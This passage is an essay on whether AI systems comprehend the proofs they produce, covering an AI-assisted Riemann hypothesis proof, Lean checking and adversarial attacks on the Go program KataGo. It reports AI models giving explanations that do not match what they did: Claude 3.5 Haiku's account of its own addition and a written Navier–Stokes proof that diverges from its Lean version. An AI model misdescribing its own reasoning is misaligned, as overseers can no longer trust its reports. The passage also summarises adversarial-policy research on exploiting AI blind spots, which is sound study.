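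### Whether people comprehend the proof

People comprehend the outline of the proof and some of its parts. Riemann stated his hypothesis in terms of the zeros of a certain function, all of which, apart from some trivial ones, should lie on a single line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. An estimate shows that certain sums over primes stay below a ceiling throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The chains of theta lifts belong here, along with a great deal of modern number theory.
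2. A zero to the right of the line would push those sums through the ceiling, so there are none.
3. Zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

The last two stages use well-understood methods, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't fully prove any of them. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those proofs.

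On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. That is less than half a percent of the original length, so most of the original was unnecessary. They also made a more readable edition that is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof evidently isn't the easiest to follow. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a talk about the proof.

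The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) treats comprehension of this kind as a matter of degree. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he ranks three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. All three have Lean proofs, so the ranking isn't about whether they are correct. The most digested result, about idealized fluids, has a proof that people can read. The second, about more realistic fluids, has a clear strategy but still needs a properly written proof. The Riemann hypothesis comes last, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest.

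The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a proof must be intelligible as well as logically valid, meaning that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, share them and build on them. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormous valid proof without grasping what made the theorem true. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that AI can now produce valid proofs that nobody understands, and that such a proof gives an answer but not a solution. Their later essay on the Riemann case, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, adds that a proof is special because a mathematician can in principle check it without trusting anyone. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, so mathematicians have to trust a program to check it.

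On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. People can read it, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within hours readers using AI models had found problems in it. At present, Masullo's draft doesn't yet establish the result, while Alpöge's proof does but gives people little help in understanding it.

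"Empty" is too harsh a word for Alpöge's proof. Hundreds of other theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and all of them are now unconditional. People also accept other things that work without knowing why they work. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, mentions programs that beat grandmasters at chess or tell cats from dogs, although nobody can say what insight they use. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians have lost something they could once count on. Sanderson (2026) explains in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians used to reward new proofs because a new proof was good evidence of new human understanding. Since that no longer holds, he proposes giving similar credit for original explanations that show where an idea comes from.

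De Toffoli and Duede define intelligibility by what human mathematicians can do with a proof, so none of this shows what the model comprehended. A machine could understand a proof without making it clear to us, or stumble on one that we later understand better than it did.

### Whether the model comprehended it

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus gives the human guide much of the credit and says that, as far as he can tell, current AI couldn't have found the proof on its own. Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who shaped the work for months, so one could argue that he supplied the comprehension and Claude did the searching.

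That can't be the whole explanation. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the later steps rely on, so he can't have supplied the comprehension there. Either Claude grasped those parts to some extent, or nobody did. Also, not every such result needs months of expert guidance. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and Torres cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

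The proof's length favours the search view, because a process that keeps whatever passes the checker will accumulate a lot of material it doesn't need. The chain of √*X* theta lifts is harder to explain that way. Lean could only check it once somebody had worked it out in detail, so the idea had to come from the guesser. There is also a reason to use as many as √*X* lifts, since each one supplies a little of something that the proof needs a lot of. But we can't tell from the finished proof whether Claude chose the number for that reason.

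An ability-based test would consist of questions that a student who understood the proof could answer, such as what would fail without a certain condition or which steps carry over to other functions. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Claude, or a study of its internal workings while it was searching. Claude did help to shorten the proof and explain it, which is some indirect evidence of understanding, since we might ask a person to do the same to find out whether they had understood.

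Another of the October proofs, which settles the Unique Games Conjecture, gives equally mixed evidence. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reactions to the written proof. She found it too badly written to read without AI, with many irrelevant citations and a central construction she called "alien craziness". But when she asked GPT-6 Astra to state sensibly what one component does, it did so by combining claims from all over the paper. An author who didn't understand the paper could easily have written the irrelevant citations, but it is harder to see how such an author could have answered her question.

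### An AI proof that people improved

People clarify some AI proofs before publishing them. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding minimum spanning trees, the problem of finding the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the map. For decades, researchers had looked for a method this fast that used no randomness, and the best earlier one came very close. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that AI generated the main ideas entirely, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the proof and made it simpler and clearer.

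If experts can find the ideas in a proof and make them clearer, its author did more than string together valid steps. That supports the structure view, but less than it may seem to, because engineers can understand the design of Dennett's termite mounds although no termite does. A proof can likewise contain ideas that experts understand but the model that produced it never did. The case does show that an AI proof needn't stay unreadable, so the Riemann proof's obscurity may be better evidence of how it was released than of how machines do mathematics.

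### A proof and its explanation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for a long time nobody knew whether they could break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that they can. A fluid that starts at rest and is set in motion by a smooth force can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, after a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found the answer under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

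OpenAI published a written proof along with the Lean version. Torres recounts that in October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two don't correspond. They argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, we may learn nothing about the written argument from a successful check.

Suppose, for example, that a written proof that *n*² + *n* is always even relies on the claim that *n*² is always even. That claim is false, since 3² is 9. An AI that has to translate the proof into Lean might instead write *n*² + *n* as *n*(*n* + 1) and use the fact that one of two consecutive integers must be even. The theorem is true and Lean would accept this proof, but the written one would still be wrong. When the two proofs differ, the Lean check doesn't show that the written one is correct, though it may be, since a theorem can have more than one valid proof.

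Aaronson has no patience with people who cite small differences between a Lean proof and its written version to deny that AI has solved the problem. He is right if the question is whether the theorem is true, but the differences matter to anyone who reads the written proof to learn why it is true. They also matter for the structure view, because a clear written explanation would otherwise be good evidence of comprehension. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it had actually added two numbers another way, and the Navier–Stokes papers suggest that something similar can happen at the frontier of research. A defender of the structure view can still say that the model had a correct argument in Lean and described it badly.

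A few days before the announcement, Tao had worried about the effect on mathematicians. He didn't expect a solution to change weather forecasting, because computer simulations of fluids already work well. The problem was valuable for the methods people would develop to solve it, and Tao (2026) feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of further advances.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

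Yates compares the Riemann proof to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked strange to experts at first but turned out to be excellent. The clearest case of a superhuman system that had failed to grasp something basic also comes from Go.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays Go better than any human being. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that their program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it wasn't good at Go in general. In Go, players capture a group of stones by surrounding it. The program would let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't react to the danger until it was too late to save the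 ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this repair and two others: training the program against a series of new attackers, and replacing the design of its network. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three resulting programs, in that order. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

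A person who has lost a ring of stones this way will usually watch out for rings of any shape. Freeborn's hypothesis of fractured understanding can be tested by correcting a mistake in one place and seeing whether related ones disappear. KataGo's case comes close to that test, and many of the related mistakes remained. KataGo could apparently judge reliably which groups were safe in ordinary games, but had not learned the general principle that a group is in danger if an opponent can surround it.

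The programs are a problem for a simple version of the structure view. KataGo succeeds in new positions in every game, so it must have learned much of the structure, but it didn't need all the structure that matters. The programs also show a weakness in tests that draw questions at random, such as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's. KataGo might pass such a test against ordinary opponents and still fail badly against someone who knows about the ring.

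This also counts against the search view, because KataGo searches through many continuations before each move. The rules settle who has won only at the end of the game. Before then, the search depends on a network's estimate of who is ahead, and that estimate was badly wrong with the ring on the board. In Lean, a wrong estimate of which step is promising only wastes time, because the checker rejects any invalid step. So search can make up for a lack of comprehension only as far as the checker can be trusted.

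### Where answers are hard to check

Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky draw nearly opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof, but they agree that checking was crucial to it. Marcus says that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing like them. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which astonished people and led to little else. He had been less certain in October, when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that such results could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell.

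The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that write proofs also write software and answer questions about law. But Marcus is right that success in mathematics doesn't show how well a model would do on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. People had therefore singled it out as hard before AI solved it. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. His argument is strong for programming and for research with quick, clear experiments. It is weaker for the parts of AI research that depend on judging which experiments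 are worth months of work.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers both testable and untestable fields. A machine that advises on a constitution can't test a thousand versions on real countries. It could test them in a simulation, or use a second network to predict how people would react, but the simulation or network would need to represent how people and institutions behave. The whole system would then have and use a model of its subject, which is what a model-based account means by comprehension. The search view can explain superhuman mathematics with rather little comprehension, but in politics, comprehension would have to be part of the checker.

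If comprehension means having a good model of a subject, superintelligence would therefore probably require a good deal of it. If it means ability, superintelligence would require it by definition. If it means knowing why something is true, the requirement is less certain, because a machine could use a good model without knowing why the model holds. If comprehension requires consciousness, none of these results is evidence about it.

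The comprehension wouldn't have to be complete, either. A learned model of how people react would be KataGo's kind of checker, excellent in the situations it was trained on but possibly blind to a simple one that hadn't come up. Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by training an opponent to look for it, and KataGo lost some games as a result. Dennett feared that people would too readily give machines authority. Anyone who gave a machine authority over a country's diplomacy would be relying on the country's rivals not to find such a blind spot first.
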